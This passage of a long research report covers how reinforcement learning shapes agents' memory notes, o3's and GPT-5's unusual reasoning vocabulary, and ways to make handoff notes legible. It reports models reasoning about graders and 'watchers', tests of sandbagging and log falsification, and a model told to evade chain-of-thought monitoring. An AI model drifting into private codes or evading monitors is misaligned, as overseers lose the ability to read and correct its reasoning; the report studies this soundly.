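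Reward affects the notes because training treats a command that writes a file like any other action. Training compares how the rest of the task went with the prediction of a second model, called a critic. If the task went better than predicted, training makes every token in the command more likely, including the text of the note. The score has no length penalty, though some tasks deduct a little when the agent fails to save the file.

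This credit for memory actions made a large difference. The trained agent succeeded on 54.4 percent of test tasks, compared with 17.4 percent for the untrained model. When Luo and colleagues left out the training signal for every response that touched a memory file, the agent reached only 21.1 percent. In a separate test, emptying the trained agent's files after the first context change cut success by 14.1 percentage points, so the agent relied on their contents.

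The paper prints notes from four successful runs:

| Task | From the agent's notes | Wording and content |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | "+Confirmed cake flavor: chocolate" | Clipped, but clear |
| Shopping, a later note | "Session 3 of 6 - select cake base" | Clear, but wrong: the third purchase was food coloring |
| Software repair | "test_spider.py runs without AttributeError anymore" | Plain, with an exact file name |
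| Web research | "took prominent part in 1798 insurrection" | Drops "a" and "the" |
| Machine learning | "next_action=NEXT_ACTION" | A form that the agent never filled in |

Some of these are telegraphic, but the untrained model may write the same way. Luo and colleagues don't compare the wording before and after training. The harness's reminder also showed the agent what the command should look like, which probably explains some of the labelled fields. The software note is under 1,000 characters, so the cap can't have forced it to be brief.

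Another mistake in the shopping notes comes before the last purchase, when the agent told itself to search for a cake topper although the next item was cookies. It still bought the right cookies, presumably because it could see the new request. A later note also refers to a file called `session1_note.md`, although the agent had saved its first note as `notes.md`. The agent may have created the second file during steps that the printed record skips.

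The machine-learning agent opened its form, found it blank, and worked out what to do from the code on disk. Both runs earned full or nearly full marks. Training on runs like these can make wrong or empty notes more likely, because the score depends only on how the task turned out.

Luo and colleagues found that training changed the model's choice of tokens more for actions that store something in memory than for actions that revise a memory. For storing, the difference was 0.216 nats per token, which means the trained model gave the tokens it chose about 24 percent more probability than the untrained model did, on a geometric average. For revising, the figure was about 3 percent. But the measure covers commands and file names as well as sentences, and can't show whether the notes became terser.

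### From reasoning text to memory files

The evidence differs by training signal and by kind of text:

| Training signal | Reasoning text | Memory text |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Large cuts in length in several models; a telegraphic style in one, from a brief description | Not tested in these experiments |
| Hard cap | Unstable training and meaningless repetition when Li and colleagues cut responses off | A lost fact in MemAgent, whose printed memories are mostly full sentences |
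| Task success alone | Odd vocabulary in some models, with no known reward for brevity | Some clipped notes from Luo and colleagues' agent, with no comparison from before training |

The last two entries for memory text are hard to separate because MemAgent and Luo and colleagues' agent both combined a cap with a reward for task success. Neither result shows that reinforcement learning changed the style of an agent's notes.

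It is still reasonable to expect a length penalty to affect agents' notes. Li and colleagues' model became briefer on tasks that it had never practiced under the penalty, so the habit could well carry over to notes. A penalty on everything an agent writes would also count the tokens in its note files. The main pressure against shortening notes is that a missing detail can make a later step fail. This pressure is much more likely to preserve details the agent needs for its score, such as a file name, than a user's prohibition that no test checks.

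Training can also change who can understand a note. An ordinary agent and its successor have no agreed code, but a model that writes and reads memories through thousands of training tasks could develop one. A reward for correct answers would not prevent this, because the score doesn't depend on whether people can read the notes. The printed memories show no sign of such a code.

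## Unusual vocabulary in reasoning after reinforcement learning

Some of OpenAI's models have used ordinary English words in their reasoning text in ways that readers can't explain. On a chemistry question, o3, a model from 2025, wrote "But vantage illusions parted" and, a few lines later, "Let's marinade." A reader can make sense of the telegraphic style that appeared under a length penalty by restoring the dropped words, and of "fix B" in the upload notes by reading the rest of the session. Neither method works for o3's sentences, and even a reader with all of its reasoning has to guess what "marinade" means.

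### How often o3 and GPT-5 used these words

OpenAI normally shows users only a summary of o3's reasoning. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, studied the full text. They compared how often each word appeared there and on the web, looking for extreme differences. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in o3's reasoning as on the web.

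That ratio is so large partly because the word is rare elsewhere. If a word made up one in ten million words on the web, 60,000 times that rate would be about one word in 170. A reader would still see it several times every page or two.

The odd words were more common when o3 answered GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, than in the tests for deception. This counts against the idea that o3 used them mainly to hide a plan from its overseers, since it had little reason to hide anything when answering science questions.

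Repeated phrases account for some of the unusual words' frequency. In the reasoning from one test of deliberate underperformance, "marinade" occurs 114 times, 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Other uses come closer to making sense. In a passage about whether someone was testing it, a version of o3 wrote that ChatGPT "is designed to disclaim illusions of oversight", which could mean that ChatGPT will deny that anyone is watching.

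METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, found the same vocabulary in GPT-5. During a coding task, GPT-5 wrote "we also must ensure marinade", followed by a call to a particular older model. METR saw the word many times but couldn't determine what it meant. From this sentence alone, "requirement" is a reasonable guess.

When a user asked GPT-5 about the sentence, it gave roughly that answer, describing a requirement that has to be "baked into" the solution. Another user who tried something similar several times got various unrelated suggestions, including letting something soak in. GPT-5 was probably guessing from the context, as a person would.

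### Words that changed meaning during training

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, follows some of o3's vocabulary through training. Metagaming is their term for reasoning about graders or overseers outside the situation the task describes. They examined saved copies of o3 from a period of capability-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

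Early in that stretch, o3 rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more of the uses referred to whoever or whatever might be judging its work. Counting words is enough to find "disclaim" and "overshadow", but Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read a lot of text to spot these three.

A changed meaning of this kind could do more harm in a memory file than "marinade" would, because a reader has no reason to question the word. In a software project, a watcher is usually a program that reacts when a file changes. If an agent left the note "don't touch the large-upload test, watchers check it", a later instance could easily search the project for a file watcher and never learn that the writer meant a grader.

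o3 also stretched the name "Redwood". Redwood Research is an AI safety organization, but the model seemed to use the name for nearly anything to do with safety or testing. Across the five tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya concentrated on, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". The rate reached about 0.35 per 1,000 reasoning tokens, or once in every 2,900.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth in metagaming. In a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the number of reasoning tokens stayed about the same.

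Schoen originally blamed the capability training for the loops of "disclaim disclaim illusions", but later found that they were far rarer in copies of o3 from before safety training. During safety training, OpenAI also trained the model to imitate examples of reasoning, and Schoen now thinks this caused most of the loops. If so, o3's strange text had at least two causes. Outsiders can't easily check Schoen's explanation because OpenAI has published only a few complete examples from the earlier copies.

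### Scoring illegible reasoning

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, by a researcher who writes as Jozdien, is the main attempt to measure illegible reasoning in models other than OpenAI's. GPT-4o scored each model's reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. DeepSeek's R1-Zero averaged 4.59, its successor R1 4.30, and QwQ, a Qwen model, 3.78. Smaller models trained on R1's output averaged about 3.3.

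The score for R1 did not replicate. R1 is an open model that many companies host, and a badly configured host can make it produce strings of unrelated words. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) repeated the experiment with Jozdien's code on a different host. As before, R1 made three attempts at each of 100 GPQA questions without seeing the answer choices, and GPT-4o graded the reasoning.

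| | Jozdien's run (host: Targon) | Repeat (host: Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the reasoning from Novita scored above 5. The gap in accuracy was widest on the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible. On those, 78 percent of the answers from Targon were wrong, compared with 48 percent from Novita. A faulty setup at Targon would explain both the gibberish and the lower accuracy. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody can compare either host with the developer's version.

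Jozdien found this convincing and accepted that the paper doesn't support some of its claims. Jozdien also reported feedback that the grader had scored some text as illegible when it was only hard to follow. A fluent but difficult proof could therefore raise a model's illegibility score even if the model's vocabulary hadn't changed.

Jozdien also tested whether illegible passages helped the models reach correct answers, by dividing each reasoning text into 5,000-character pieces, cutting the text off where the score passed 6, and having the model answer at once. Accuracy fell, but the cut also removed any sensible steps after that point. If a model is adding four numbers and writes "marinade marinade" before the last two, cutting at "marinade" will spoil the answer even if the word does nothing. Jozdien got similar results with 500-character pieces, which makes it less likely that legible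 text was being cut along with the illegible text in large pieces, but any useful steps after the cut were still lost.

In another test, Jozdien had a model attempt each of 100 questions 100 times. Overall, the more legible attempts were about as likely to be correct as the others, though legible reasoning did better on some questions and worse on others. If illegible reasoning gave a general advantage, it should have shown up here. Jozdien thinks the results for Qwen depend less on the choice of host than those for R1, but isn't sure.

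*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a LessWrong post, also describes difficulty reproducing the behavior in open models and limits on what a language-model judge can detect. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) starts from the idea that one model may monitor another's reasoning or learn from it. A score from GPT-4o doesn't show whether a less capable model could follow the same passage.

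### What is known about the models of 2026

Much less reasoning has been published from the newer models that replaced o3, GPT-5, R1 and QwQ. Excerpts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still contained "marinade" and "illusions". Two published examples from GPT-5.2 contained none of o3's odd words, but two are too few to show that GPT-5.2 never uses them.

Apollo Research found that 0.55 percent of the reasoning tokens from GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from February 2026, were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the 0.016 percent for GPT-5. The foreign words often fitted the English sentences around them, and they were more frequent when the model was repeating itself. Readers can translate a foreign word that fits its sentence, so such words are easier to understand than "marinade".

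The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out in September 2026. The card reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought. Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect a given kind of behavior. For most output lengths, Astra's was significantly lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

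The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. The company has seen no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and suggests that evasion may be a risk mostly in tasks that need little reasoning. According to the OpenAI system card, Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

A model can have low monitorability without using strange vocabulary. In an earlier comparison by OpenAI at the highest reasoning settings, o3 was more monitorable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though Claude's reasoning was much easier to read. A forbidden plan can appear in reasoning that uses peculiar words, or be missing from reasoning written in fluent English. Astra's result is a reason for concern about oversight, but it isn't evidence that o3's unusual vocabulary has returned or spread.

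### Does vocabulary drift by default?

People on LessWrong have argued at length about why o3 uses the vocabulary it does. Schoen argues that when training scores only the outcome, words will drift in meaning unless the developer acts to prevent it. Such training doesn't reward reasoning for being clear to a person. If the model starts using "watchers" to mean a grader and its answers stay correct, the score gives it no reason to return to the ordinary meaning.

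The saved copies of o3 are Schoen's best evidence, because they show the same model earlier and later in training. Among other developers, DeepSeek reported repetition and mixed languages in R1-Zero, then trained R1 on readable examples and rewarded it for keeping to one language. In its report on the coding model CWM, Meta found that gibberish usually declines early in reinforcement learning because it scores badly, but can increase later if some attempts that contain it succeed.

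nostalgebraist replies that no other family of models writes reasoning as strange as o3's. The comparison includes Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, and some of those models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. On the chemistry question that led o3 to write about vantage and illusions, R1 wrote full sentences such as "Perhaps I misread the name." If outcome-based training were enough to cause o3's vocabulary, one would expect at least one other developer to have produced something similar. On this view, o3's text results from details of its training or from the text it learned from beforehand.

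Schoen answers that plain reasoning from other companies' models is weak evidence, because outsiders don't know what those companies did to it. Anthropic trained Claude's reasoning directly until recently. It has said it stopped starting with Claude 4.5, but those later models still learned from reasoning that earlier models wrote, and some reasoning reached a grader by accident.

OpenAI has graded reasoning by accident too. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. Because a company can put pressure on a model's reasoning without intending to, its account of its intended training may not explain why the reasoning is readable.

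As nostalgebraist points out, this defense means that no observation of a finished model could count against the theory, because strange text supports it and plain text is taken to mean that someone must have intervened. Some of the interventions that outsiders know about also didn't have the expected effect. OpenAI's safety training acted directly on o3's reasoning and apparently made it less legible. The later Claude models don't seem to have become harder to read after Anthropic stopped training their reasoning, though the theory implies that they should have. They may have stayed readable because they learned from earlier models' readable text, which would mean that a good starting point can be enough.

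Another sceptic accepts that o3's reasoning is strange but argues that most odd-looking reasoning in open models is ordinary human shorthand. The evidence comes from DeepSeek V3.2, a since-superseded model trained with both a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model's reasoning became terser as it went on. Forms of "to be" became rarer, and spaces after punctuation disappeared.

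DeepSeek's abbreviations mostly didn't save tokens, which suggests the model wasn't inventing a more efficient code. "Dog" is one token and its short form "Dg" is two, while "Cat" and "Ct" are one each. A passage took 92 tokens with the short forms and 89 with the names written out. This is a real example of the effect in the made-up upload sentence.

The occasional Chinese in open models' reasoning also seems to come from text written by people. In one example, a phrase contained a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by pronunciation. A model doesn't type, so it most likely learned the error from text that someone had typed in a hurry.

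This is good evidence that DeepSeek V3.2 hasn't invented a new language, but Schoen claims instead that familiar words acquire new meanings. The DeepSeek examples don't explain why o3's use of "watchers" changed. Human-style shorthand can also be unreadable to everyone except its writer.

The same sceptic suggested that the published examples of odd text might be about one in a thousand, but conceded after seeing the word frequencies that the words are very common in o3. The published passages may still make the words look more meaningful, or more sinister, than they are in routine work.

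There is strong evidence that vocabulary drifted during o3's training, but much weaker evidence that such drift happens by default. GPT-5 adds little evidence because it shares unusual words with o3, which suggests that it inherited them from o3 or from a common ancestor. R1's original illegibility score can no longer support the general claim, and the R1-Zero and CWM reports describe repetition and gibberish more than stable words with new meanings. Claude and the other models with readable reasoning don't refute the claim as long as their training is unknown.

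### Three explanations for the vocabulary

If a model is under pressure to be brief, the most natural explanation for its unusual words is that they are useful shorthand. A model that often refers to "whoever may be grading this outside the task" could save tokens by writing "watchers" instead, much as people coin jargon.

The odd words could also be leftover habits with no function. Because training credits every token in a successful attempt, it also reinforces tokens that didn't help. Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens to solve a hard problem, including the phrase "disclaim disclaim illusions". Rewarding the correct answer makes that phrase a little more likely next time, even if the model would have succeeded without it. This matches Meta's account of successful attempts that contain gibberish.

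The odd words may pass from one model to the next through training data. Before reinforcement learning, a developer may train a new model on an older model's reasoning text, and the new model then learns these words along with the older model's methods.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful compression | The words save tokens, and replacing them makes reasoning longer or less accurate | "Watchers" increasingly refers to overseers | Loops waste tokens; DeepSeek V3.2's short forms mostly save none |
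| Leftover habit | Removing the words changes nothing, and they recur in fixed phrases | Most uses of "marinade" in one test are in a single phrase | Some uses of "disclaim" fit their sentences |
| Inheritance | Related models share the words, and unrelated models don't | o3 and GPT-5 share "marinade" and "illusions"; no similar vocabulary in DeepSeek or Qwen | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b doesn't use the words |

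All three explanations can be true of the same model. A phrase could begin as an accident, acquire a use, and pass to the next model through its training text. Inheritance can't explain where o3's words came from unless an earlier model already used them. The exception in the table isn't decisive, because OpenAI may have filtered the words out of gpt-oss-120b's training text. Schoen suggests this but calls it a guess.

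The loops look like leftover habits. A user asked o3 to think about a string of eight of its odd words until it worked out what they meant. It tried synonyms, initials and a cipher, then wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a loop. Repeating the phrase was a very inefficient way to get whatever it contributed. "Watchers" is different, because deleting the word from a sentence about who might check the answer would remove part of the thought.

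A fairer test would be to remove only the nonsensical words, instead of cutting the text short, and then train the model on the edited reasoning so that it gets used to working without them. One critic of Jozdien's paper gave 90 percent odds that accuracy would fall by no more than 3 percent in any of the models studied. Jozdien expected a larger fall for models whose reasoning is as illegible as o3's, partly because it is hard to tell which words matter. Jozdien considered running a similar experiment but never did.

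### Could the vocabulary reach memory files?

The same model writes both the reasoning and the memory file, often moments apart. If it calls a requirement a "marinade" while planning, that word is in its context when it writes the note, and models tend to reuse recent words in their context. GPT-5 wrote the reminder to "ensure marinade" while preparing code for an agent task, a point at which a coding agent might also update a progress log.

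Some designs remove the step, as MEM1 does by combining reasoning and memory. Training an agent the way Luo and colleagues did could also reinforce odd words in notes from successful runs.

There are also good reasons to expect the language in files to stay more ordinary than the language in private reasoning. A Markdown file resembles the documentation and project notes that a model learned from, while less published text resembles private reasoning. Developers also train models on text that users see, and users would object to odd uses of words like "marinade" in a README. o3's answers had quirks in typography and style, but observers describe those separately from the vocabulary in its reasoning.

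That protection depends on the model treating the file as something other people will read. A progress log that a supervisor checks every morning is close to a document, but a scratch file that only the agent opens, in a training task that scores only the final result, is much closer to reasoning.

A later instance might not understand the words even if they got into a file. A user put several of o3's odd words, including "disclaim" and "marinade", into a request for a sudoku puzzle, and the summary of o3's reasoning didn't mention them. When the user replaced them with random words such as "glitch" and "quantum", o3 noticed the new words and tried to interpret them. Another user got less clear results with the same prompt, and neither user could see o3's full reasoning.

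If o3 does skip its own vocabulary in prompts, it could do the same with a memory file, which also arrives as input. A later instance might read "ensure marinade: large-upload test" and overlook the requirement. So the vocabulary may not work as a private code between instances, and could be undefined for the agent as well as for the person checking its work.

The evidence from o3 and GPT-5 comes from their reasoning and includes no memory file that uses "disclaim", "marinade" or "watchers" in these special senses. The printed notes from MemAgent and from Luo and colleagues' agent don't contain such vocabulary either, but those agents run on Qwen models rather than the OpenAI models that use it, so one would not expect to find it there anyway.

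The closest case from a deployed agent is Mythos Preview's "researcher-1 died", but that is a normal figure of speech among programmers. It also didn't come from a memory file. OpenAI's agents would be a better place to look, since users could search Codex's local memory files for these words.

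## How well people can read these notes, and what makes them clearer

Searching Codex's memory files for "marinade" would find only the strangest notes. A note can consist of ordinary words and still be hard to act on, like this one from the upload project, which no real agent wrote:

> The storage upgrade is done. The large upload test passes with the shim. The limit stays, as agreed on the call. Before release, drop the shim and redo the skipped ones.

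A shim is a small piece of code that lets two mismatched parts work together. The shim in the agent's note was the function `join_parts_compat`, "the limit" was the server's 60-second limit, which the user had refused on a video call to raise, and "the skipped ones" were three tests. A newcomer, unlike the agent, has only the note and the project's files. There are several ways to measure how much of the meaning a newcomer can recover, and they give very different results for this note.

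### Readability formulas and ratings by a model

The Flesch Reading Ease formula uses only the length of the sentences and words:

> score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher score means easier text. The note has 31 words, 4 sentences and 40 syllables, so it scores just under 90, which is supposed to suit a sixth-grader. It would score the same with "cat" in place of "shim". Exact file names would lower the score because they are long, so a developer who tuned an agent's notes to this formula would discourage the details that let a reader trace anything.

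Another model can rate the note instead, taking its meaning into account. A good one would probably flag "the skipped ones". But it might also fill in a plausible meaning for "the shim" without treating it as a guess, and it can't tell which names a reader could look up unless it has the project's files. A rater can also be too harsh. The one that scored R1's reasoning apparently marked down some text that was merely difficult.

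Ratings also depend on which model gives them. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, had two models judge whether an agent's work followed a project's instructions, then labelled cases by hand. The models disagreed in 25 of the labelled cases, and the labels matched GPT-5.6 Luna in 22 of these and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 2. The models judged compliance, not clarity, but anyone who relies on one model's clarity ratings should also check them against people's.

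### Counting undefined references

To count undefined references, someone lists everything in the note that a reader has to identify and looks for each item in the project's files:

| Reference | What a newcomer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the storage upgrade | The merged branch `storage-v2` | Defined |
| the large upload test | `tests/test_large_upload.py` | Defined |
| the shim | No match for "shim", and two functions that could be one | Undefined |
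| the limit | A 60-second limit and a 5 MB limit on each piece | Undefined |
| the call | Nothing | Undefined |
| release | Version 1.4 in the release plan | Defined |
| the skipped ones | Three skipped tests, and a list of skipped files | Undefined |

Four of the seven references are undefined. This count is more useful than the Flesch score because the writer can use it to find what to repair. But it weights every reference equally, although a mistake about "the limit" could disrupt other services, while "the call" only hides where a decision came from. It also misses whatever the agent left out, such as the reason for keeping the limit, and it doesn't detect false claims. The earlier note that wrongly blamed the storage client has no undefined references.

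### Asking a newcomer to carry on

In a resumption test, a newcomer gets the note and the files but not the original session, and has to answer questions or finish the task. For this note, the questions might be:

1. Which function makes the large-upload test pass for now?
2. Which limit must stay, and who decided that?
3. Why must it stay?
4. What has to happen before release?

From the note alone, a newcomer could answer only part of the last question. With the files, a capable agent might search the project's history for the change that made the test pass, find `join_parts_compat` there, and remove it before release. The agent would then finish the task, and nobody would learn that the note was unclear. To find out what the note contributed, the tester needs a second newcomer who gets the files but not the note.

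Finishing the task also doesn't show that the newcomer understood the ban on raising the limit, because the newcomer may never have had a reason to raise it. The tester has to ask about prohibitions directly.

The most important choice is who takes the test, because a model may understand a note that a person can't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could answer questions from Ustynov's compressed log, but a person would have to keep checking the list of codes. If a supervisor has to approve an agent's work, some of the newcomers tested should be people, and the tester should record how long they take as well as what they get right.

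### What readability studies of context files found

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the Flesch readability formula to 2,303 context files from 1,925 public code repositories. Context files are instructions that coding agents load at the start of a session.

| Tool | Files | Median length in words | Median Flesch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 922 | 485 | 42.39 |
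| GitHub Copilot | 687 | 535 | 44.39 |
| OpenAI Codex | 694 | 335.5 | 51.41 |

Scores between 30 and 50 count as difficult, at about college level, and scores between 50 and 60 as fairly difficult. By this measure, the typical context file is much harder to read than the note about the shim.

The researchers checked the formula against the judgment of one person, who labelled 100 of the files easy, normal or hard without seeing their scores. The rank correlation between labels and scores was only 0.19, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The researchers then read ten files from each of three score bands. The high-scoring files were mostly bullet lists of short commands, and the formula treated tool names as one-syllable words. The low-scoring files had dense prose about how the software fits together, and often gave the fullest explanations. Codex files may therefore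 score better because they contain more lists, without being any clearer.

One person's judgment is also a weak test of whether notes are clear. An experienced programmer may find a file easy to read and still be unable to tell which of two functions it refers to.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues chose the files by filename, regardless of who wrote them. Anthropic says that users write CLAUDE.md, and recommends adding whatever a new teammate would need to be productive. But the repositories came from a collection of projects that coding agents contribute to, so agents probably wrote some of the files. Chakrabarti started from the same list of repositories and selected 11 in which someone had completely rewritten the file. Five of those rewrites carried a coding agent's signature, such as a line naming it as co-author. People can also commit an agent's text under their own names, so signatures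 give only a minimum count of agent-written files. Researchers could still use them to roughly compare how readable people's files and agents' files are.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) separates files written by developers from files generated by a model, but it measures whether agents solve their tasks, not whether the files are readable. Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4 percent on average, which could easily be chance. The model's files lowered it by 0.5 percent on one set of tasks and 2 percent on the other, which could also be chance. When the two kinds of file were compared directly, agents solved more tasks with the developers' files, and the difference was statistically significant.

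The developers may have known things that a model couldn't find in the code, so this doesn't mean that they wrote more clearly. Their files also made the agents take 3.34 more steps on average and raised costs by up to 19 percent.

### When another model takes over

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a Qwen agent at 181 points in 75 software repairs and had another agent, running on Qwen, Gemma or Devstral, continue from the same files. The second agent received either the files alone or the files plus one of the following: the full record of the earlier session, a free-form summary, or notes under fixed headings such as changed files, test evidence and uncertainty. An event in the table is one action by the agent or one result from a tool.

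| Successor | Measure | Files only | Full record | Summary | Fixed headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Tasks solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Qwen | Median events | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Gemma | Tasks solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Gemma | Median events | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Devstral | Tasks solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |
| Devstral | Median events | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |

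Notes saved all three successors considerable work, but they clearly raised the share of solved tasks only for Devstral. Notes with fixed headings did no better overall than free-form summaries. In 61 of the 181 cases, the earlier agent had already solved the problem, so the successor only had to leave the solution intact.

Agents that took over with only the files completed between 13.6 and 23.6 percent of the 110 unfinished repairs. With the best kind of handoff for each model, they completed between 23.6 and 28.2 percent. Context helped more when the earlier agent had seen a test fail and had begun to respond, since the files alone don't show what it had tested or why it made its last change.

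The full record cut the number of events by 57 to 59 percent for every successor. Qwen's notes cut it by 44 to 46 percent for Qwen but by only 20 to 33 percent for the other two models. Qwen may understand its own notes better than other models do. Or the models may differ in how much they check before acting, and Gemma had less to save because it needed only 49 events without notes. KC and Budathoki also tested all nine pairings of the three models as writer and reader, and the full record saved work in each one. Comparing the notes across those pairings would be a good way to decide between the two explanations.

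The notes in this experiment were probably better than what a busy agent leaves behind, because the model had the session's log in front of it and was writing for a successor. All the successors were models, and a person might rank the options differently. The successor's first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters with the full record, roughly an hour's reading for a person, and about 10,000 with either kind of notes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), working for METR and Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents' messages and reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context.

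### Compaction output that users cannot read

OpenAI encrypts only part of what its hosted compaction returns. A sample response in OpenAI's API reference contains a user's request for a web page about a "dog petting cafe" in plain text, followed by an unreadable string.

According to a version of OpenAI's documentation quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the service kept every user message word for word and replaced the agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with the encrypted item. Another OpenAI passage says only that the result can include items from the earlier context besides the encrypted one.

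The arrangement in the forum thread would keep the ban on raising the 60-second limit readable if the user had typed it, but not the agent's discovery that version 1 of the storage client can't join the pieces.

OpenAI may have reasons for the encryption other than hiding the agent's work from its users. The documentation describes hosted compaction as suitable for customers who don't allow OpenAI to retain their data. Those customers store the item themselves and send it back with the next request.

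Readability formulas, outside raters and reference counts are useless on an encrypted item. Only a resumption test works, and the reader must be a model on OpenAI's service. Developers who want people to follow the work can have the agent keep a separate log, as in the 25-hour Codex run, but a person reading the log can't tell whether it matches the encrypted item.

### Telling the agent to write for a stranger

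The note about the shim could have read:

> The storage client upgrade is done (branch `storage-v2`). The large-upload test passes only because `join_parts_compat` in `src/upload/send.py` works around a bug in version 2.0. Keep the server's 60-second limit, because the user says other services share the server (October 2, 2026). Before release 1.4, remove that workaround and run the three tests that `tests/test_resume.py` skips.

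This version has 55 words instead of 31. A newcomer could answer all four questions from it, though its Flesch score is lower because its sentences and words are longer.

In their prompts, OpenAI and Anthropic already instruct the model to write for someone new to the work, but a model with the whole session in context may not detect what it has left out.

Having a fresh instance check the note should work better than the instruction alone. Before the session ends, the harness could give a new instance the note and the project's files and have it list the references it can't identify. The original instance still has the answers in its context and can add them to the note. This takes at least one more model call, and it will miss whatever only a person would find unclear.

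A template can remind the agent what to include. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), a design for teams of Claude Code agents, has a handoff command that records progress, the files the agent touched, decisions, open questions and the purpose of the task. According to the design, the purpose is the part most easily lost in a handoff. The command also marks suggested next steps as optional, so the receiving agent doesn't have to copy the first agent's method. This is a design and not a test, and the results for fixed headings are a reason not to expect much from the format itself.

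As another easy precaution, KC and Budathoki told each successor to treat the notes as historical evidence and to check them against the files before relying on them. This should help most when a note is clear but wrong.

### Glossaries, dates and links

A glossary gives a label one definition that every note can use. Whether it saves tokens depends on how often the label occurs. Suppose "`join_parts_compat` in `src/upload/send.py`" takes 15 tokens, "the shim" takes 2, and a glossary entry takes 18. For one use, the label and its entry take 20 tokens, 5 more than the full name. For five uses, they take 28 tokens instead of 75. An agent should therefore write out the full name if it would use the label only once.

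The closest test of a glossary is Ustynov's decoder, which let the model look up codes instead of guessing at them. This offset some of the extra tokens that the codes caused, but ordinary names still took fewer. A person would also have to open the glossary if it were in a separate file.

Glossaries also need upkeep. If someone renames `join_parts_compat` without updating its entry, the entry misleads readers of every note that mentions "the shim". Correcting that one entry fixes the problem for all of those notes.

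*Agent memory as a file format*, a programmer's proposal for storing agents' memories, puts a creation date and a last-updated date on each page so that readers can judge how likely the page is to be out of date. The last-updated date can mislead, because correcting one sentence makes the whole page look recent. In a long note, it is safer to date each decision, as the rewritten upload note does.

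The same proposal recommends web links to sources, so that a later agent can check doubtful claims. A link also shows whether a claim came from the user or from a stranger on an issue tracker, a distinction that summaries often lose. Links are useful only while their targets exist, which is another reason to keep an append-only record of the original sessions. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a system in which every note derived from such a record cites its source.

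The proposal also has agents write ordinary prose instead of lists of "distilled facts", on the grounds that a fact without its context makes little sense to an agent or a person. This is an experienced user's opinion, not a test result, but it fits the upload example, where a reader given only the distilled fact "The limit stays" can't tell which limit it is or why it stays.

### Stating reasons

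People rarely record why an instruction exists. Chakrabarti found a phrase such as "because" or "so that" in only 0.9 percent of 247,694 instructions from context files. This makes old instructions hard to remove safely. Two instructions may cover the same requirement, so deleting either one is harmless but deleting both is not. Testing every combination in a file with 39 instructions, the median number, would take about 550 billion trials. Someone who knows what each instruction is for can usually decide which to remove without running these tests.

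The history of the files supports this explanation. The person who wrote an instruction was 1.33 times as likely to delete it as other contributors. Files that had ever included a reason were about a third less likely to be rewritten wholesale, though teams that write down reasons may just maintain their files better.

Comments nearly eliminated unnecessary instructions in Chakrabarti's 51-round simulation. In another experiment, Chakrabarti mixed 16 irrelevant instructions into sets of real users' requirements, which lowered a model's compliance with the relevant ones from 65.6 to 41.5 percent. After models maintained the files for three rounds, compliance was 50.4 percent when the maintainers left no comments and 62.0 percent when they recorded their reasoning.

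Comments account for 11.6 of the 24 points lost, a little under half, although Chakrabarti says they recovered most of the loss. The file with comments regained about 20 points, and the file without them regained about 9. When a second model judged the same answers, comments accounted for 7.8 points, or about a third of the loss. These shares are approximate, because the percentages before and after maintenance may not cover exactly the same requirements.

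Chakrabarti also tried this on 11 real context files. A model worked out the reason for each instruction from the project's history, and another model pruned the file with or without those reasons. Agents met 44.2 percent of the requirements when they used files pruned with the reasons, and 37.6 percent when they used files pruned without them. The experiment covered 37 tasks and a single round of pruning, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

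What the comment contained mattered a great deal. In one comparison, files without comments ended 84.1 percent larger than they needed to be, and files with free-form explanations ended 83.6 percent larger. Comments in a fixed form left the files 6 percent smaller than the reference size. The fixed form included:

- the failure that led to the instruction, in its exact words;
- the maintainer's guess about the requirement, with the evidence for it;
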